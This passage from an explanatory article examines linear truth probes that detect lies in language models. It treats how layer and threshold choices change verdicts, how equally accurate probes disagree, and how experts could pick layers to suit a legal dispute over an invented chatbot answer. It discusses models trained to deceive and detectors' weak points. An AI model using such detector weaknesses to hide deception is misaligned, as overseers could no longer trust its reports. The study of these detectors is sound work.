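Three consecutive layers therefore passed by chance at least 20 times as often as they would if the layers were independent. Five consecutive layers were enough to bring the error rate close to the intended 5% in this model, but a language model might need a different number. Researchers could find the number they need by shuffling the labels in their own truth data.

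### Choosing which layers to combine

Combining layers still requires choosing which ones to include. Distant layers share fewer errors, so averaging their scores removes more noise, but they are also more likely to classify the same statement differently. In the simplified model of negation, a true negated sentence scores −3 at a layer where association is stronger and 3 at a layer where general truth is stronger. The average is 0, so the combined detector can't classify negated sentences. As with a single layer, a test on affirmative sentences would not reveal the problem.

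Choosing layers by their training results doesn't solve this either. In Jayabahu's game with an ally and a rival, probes trained only on ally trials were fully reversed at layers 29 to 42 of Gemma-2-9B in one run. Probes at all fourteen layers gave the same wrong ranking, so a rule that required five consecutive layers to agree would have accepted it. The six depths that Hollinsworth and colleagues used would include at least two of these layers, 34 and 38. Both would probably pass the training-loss rule, because a reversed probe can fit the ally trials perfectly.

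### Training data that mislead every layer

A joint probe trained only on ally trials would have the same problem, because nothing in those trials indicates which layers track the truth. Adding labelled rival trials to the training data would help, but doing that also fixed the single-layer probes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed much of their training data to prevent a similar confusion. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the earlier reply can be honest or deceptive. "Yes" is honest after an honest reply and a lie after a deceptive one, while "No" is the reverse. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes", whichever layers it uses. Their detectors' results on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training data grew, up to the full set.

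Reversals on unfamiliar data remain common. After a lie-detection contest in July 2026, the research group EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe was significantly reversed on at least one dataset unlike its training data. For its contest entry, the group had used a probe only on transcripts where an AI agent used tools and a separate judge model found no factual claims to check.

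## How the layer can change the verdict on one disputed statement

A probe's accuracy describes its results over many statements, but a dispute may concern only one. Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer a false answer, and the company and the customer disagree about whether the model "knew" it was false. Probes on two different layers can be equally accurate on average and still give opposite verdicts on that answer.

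### How often equally accurate layers disagree

Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of statements that the probes at two layers get wrong, and c the share that both get wrong. The first probe alone is wrong on e₁ − c of the statements, and the second alone on e₂ − c. There are only two possible verdicts, so the probes disagree exactly when one of them is wrong:

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2c

If both probes are 90% accurate, they never disagree when they make the same mistakes, and they disagree on 20% of statements when they share none. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of statements (0.1 × 0.1), and they disagree on 18%.

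Finding the real rate is easy for a researcher who keeps every verdict. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 statements.

| | Layer 20 right | Layer 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 right | 870 | 30 |
| Layer 14 wrong | 30 | 70 |

Both layers are 90% accurate, and they disagree on 60 statements (6%). Each is right on 30 of those. Equally accurate layers always split their disagreements evenly, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one layer's verdict over the other's.

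A layer profile gives e₁ and e₂ but not c. In Marín's tests of LLaMA-2 13B, for example, accuracy was 85% at the best layer and 76% at the last, so the verdicts from the two layers could differ on anywhere from 9% to 39% of the answers. Machine-learning researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for the general problem, in which equally good models make different predictions about the same individual.

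In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared a probe's answers item by item with the model's own answers, rather than with those of a probe at another layer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the probe for GPT-J was right 62.5% of the time and the model 61.8%. The model was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the probe was right where the model was wrong. On science exam questions, the probe scored 88.6% and the model 84.1%, but a weighted average of their probabilities scored 90.5%. To produce that gain, the model must have been right and the probe wrong on at least 1.9% of all questions, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8.3%.

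Liu and colleagues found that probes at different layers had similar average accuracy, but those probes may not have got the same questions right.

### An invented dispute

Suppose the chatbot told the customer that a heater was safe to use in a bathroom when it was not. The customer's lawyers argue that the model represented the answer as false and gave it anyway. The company replies that the model represented it as true and made a mistake.

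Each side hires an expert to run truth probes on the answer. The probes were tested on reference statements that the model consistently accepts or rejects when it has no reason to lie. At each of three layers, the scores for accepted and rejected statements form two bell curves of equal width, the threshold is halfway between them, and the probe is 90% accurate.

| Layer | Score | Threshold | Standard deviation | Distance from threshold | Verdict |
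|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 standard deviations | True |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.1 standard deviations | False |
| 20 | −2.2 | −1.0 | 4.0 | −0.3 standard deviations | False |

The company's expert reports the result from a probe at layer 12, and the customer's expert reports the result from a probe at layer 20. Each can truthfully tell the court that their probe is 90% accurate.

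Raw scores can't be compared across layers. Layer 16 has the highest score of the three, but its verdict is "false" because its threshold is also higher. Dividing each score's distance from its threshold by the standard deviation puts the layers on a common scale, where all three scores are close to their thresholds.

For a score this close to the threshold, the choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of layer. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.2 at layer 16 would change the verdict to "true", but would reduce the probe's accuracy on the reference statements only from 90% to about 89.7%. At each layer, about 18% of the reference statements would also score within half a standard deviation of the threshold.

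A third possibility is that the model had no information about the heater. Liu and colleagues call a model's confident wrong answer "confabulation" if the probe's result is uncertain, and reserve "deception" for cases where the probe gives the right answer with high confidence. Three scores near the threshold look more like confabulation, which neither expert's verdict covers.

### What conflicting verdicts are worth

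A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If a probe correctly classifies 90% of the statements a model represents as true and 90% of those it represents as false, a "false" verdict is nine times as likely when the model represents the statement as false (0.9) as when it represents it as true (0.1).

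If two such probes have independent errors and give opposite verdicts, we multiply their ratios:

9 × 1/9 = 1

When two layers with equal error rates disagree about a statement, their readings cancel out and the odds that it is true stay what they were before probing. This holds even if the errors are correlated. If one layer were 95% accurate and the other 90%, with independent errors, the likelihood ratio would be 19/9, or about 2.1, in favour of the more accurate layer's verdict. If the odds were even before probing, that verdict would have a 68% chance of being right.

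The ratio of 9 is an average over all statements that get the same verdict, and a score near the threshold is weaker evidence. If the scores of true and false statements form bell curves of equal width and the probe is 90% accurate, a score z standard deviations above the threshold favours "true" by a factor of e^(2.56z). In the heater dispute, layer 12 favours "true" by 2.8 to 1, while layers 16 and 20 favour "false" by 1.3 to 1 and 2.2 to 1. Multiplying the three ratios gives about even odds, whereas a majority vote gives "false".

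Even a clear verdict has to be weighed against how often the model represents the chatbot's wrong answers as false. If it does so for only one in 20, the odds start at 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio of 9 raises them to 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%, so an honest mistake would still be more likely.

### Picking the layer that suits a conclusion

An expert who can test the disputed statement at every layer before choosing one can often find a layer that gives the verdict they want. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the probe at each one is wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 32 probes classify a true statement correctly is 0.9³², or about 3%, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one labels it false.

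The layers of a real model make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure is lower. The next table assumes that the scores follow bell curves, as in the heater dispute, and that their noise is equally correlated between every pair of layers.

| Correlation between layers | Chance that at least one of 32 layers is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 1 | 10% |

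Even at a correlation of 0.9, someone who can choose the layer can find a wrong verdict 26% of the time, compared with 10% when the layer is fixed. Using a single correlation is a simplification, so the figures in this table are not estimates for any particular model. Researchers can measure a model's true figure by testing every layer on statements with known answers and calculating the share that at least one layer gets wrong.

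An expert who can also choose the tokens, the type of probe and the threshold has many more chances to get a particular verdict. Even an honest expert makes this kind of selection if they try a few layers, get a puzzling result at the first and settle on one that "works". A permutation test that repeats the search over layers can show that a probe's accuracy on a dataset isn't luck, but not that the verdict on one statement was independent of the search.

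### What an expert would have to disclose

The most useful protection is to fix the layer and the threshold before anyone runs the probe on the disputed statement. The expert could give both sides a dated record of these choices, the probe's weights and the tokens it reads. The weights matter because refitting the probe can change its verdict even at the same layer.

The expert should also list every layer tried, including those in preliminary runs. A verdict from layer 20 is weaker evidence if the expert looked at 32 layers and reported one than if the expert looked only at layer 20.

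After the main reading, it takes little extra work to run the probes at all the other layers and publish the statement's full profile, with each score given as a distance from its threshold in standard deviations. In the heater dispute, the profile would show that the verdict changes between layers 12 and 16 and that no score is far from the threshold. It would also show whether a verdict holds over many consecutive layers or only at one.

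Error rates are the hardest item to supply because they must be measured on statements of the same kind as the disputed one. If a probe was tested only on facts about cities, its error rate on product advice in a chat is unknown. The expert should report separately how often the probe labels true statements false and how often it labels false statements true, since a detector can have a good AUROC and still catch no lies at its threshold.

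The sample also has to be large enough. If the probe is right on 45 of 50 comparable statements, its measured accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The likelihood ratio for a verdict could then be anything from less than 4 to more than 20.

A claim about what a model knew also requires reference statements for which the model's beliefs have been established independently. Cooney and colleagues found that models trained to deceive, which researchers use to test lie detectors, often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm from the models' written reasoning and from other tasks. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on lies that models were instructed to tell.

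A judge model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. They concluded that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". A single verdict in a dispute is that kind of claim, so even full disclosure might only show that the evidence is weak.

### How this compares with the rules for expert evidence

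US federal courts already require much of this from experts. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony meets four conditions:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

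Average accuracy alone cannot satisfy the last condition, because a probe may be reliable in general but not at the chosen layer on this kind of statement.

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, lists five factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Truth probes do reasonably well on testing and peer review. They do worse on standards and acceptance because researchers have no agreed rule for choosing a layer. The manual adds that, since a 2023 amendment, judges should also check that experts don't overstate what their method can show. An expert who told a jury that the model "knew" would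 find that claim hard to defend under this requirement.

The official notes printed with the rule in the U.S. Code include further factors that bear on the choice of layer. One is whether experts developed their opinions expressly to testify, which would count against a layer chosen after reading the disputed answer. Another is whether they have accounted for obvious alternative explanations, such as the possibility that the probe detects wording rather than truth.

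But the notes also give the two experts in the heater dispute some support. They cite a ruling that a court can't exclude testimony just because the expert used one test rather than another, if the field accepts both tests and both give reliable results. Reliability is a lower standard than correctness. A judge might therefore let both experts testify and leave the conflict to cross-examination, if each could first show that their choice of layer was sound.

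A separate proposal, Rule 707, would apply similar standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee responsible published it for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 its chair wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that the committee did not recommend acting on the rule for now and would study it further. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and it would require reasonable notice to the other side.

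According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The delay or loss of the rule may make little difference to truth probes, because a party would probably need an expert to explain a probe's reading, and Rule 702 already covers experts.

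### When every layer gives the same verdict

A defender of truth probes could reply that the heater example is unfair because its scores are close to the threshold. A clear-cut statement may get the same verdict at every layer past the middle of the model.

The bell-curve model supports this reply, because most disagreement between layers in the model comes from borderline statements. Suppose that two layers are each 90% accurate, that the noise in their scores has a correlation of 0.9, and that true and false statements are equally common. If the first layer's score is 0.1 standard deviations above the threshold, the second layer gives the opposite verdict about 41% of the time. This falls to about 1% at 1 standard deviation and to less than one in a million at 2.5.

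Long and colleagues provide some evidence that simple facts behave this way. They plotted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for statements about cities along the two directions of greatest variance. True and false statements began to separate at layer 8, were almost completely separable by layer 14, and stayed apart through the final layer, 32. A probe should therefore give the same verdict on a typical city statement at any layer from 14 to 32.

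True and false statements may separate less clearly when people dispute them. When Long and colleagues made the same plots for two sets of claims on open topics, true and false claims overlapped at every layer. The plots show only two directions, so a probe can still find a difference along another, as theirs did to some extent. But Llama itself, when told to be truthful, correctly labelled only 76% and 77% of the claims in the two sets, compared with 97% of simple affirmative statements.

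A large margin also does not rule out a reversal. A reversal can produce a confident wrong verdict at many layers in a row, as in Jayabahu's game with an ally and a rival.

To show that a statement is clear-cut, an expert would first name a range of layers, say 16 to 32, and then test every layer in it on reference statements of the same kind. These should include affirmative and negated sentences, and both honest answers and lies. The important figure is how often the verdict is right when all 17 layers agree. In an invented example, they agree on 300 of 400 statements and are right on 294 of those, or 98%. If the error rate were the same for true and false statements, a unanimous verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 49.

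The expert would then run the probes from the same layers on the disputed answer and on its negation, "The heater is not safe to use in a bathroom." If the probes work on this statement, the negation should get the opposite verdict at every layer in the range. If both get the same verdict, or if the verdict varies between layers as it does on the other 100 reference statements, the expert should report that the probes can't settle the question.
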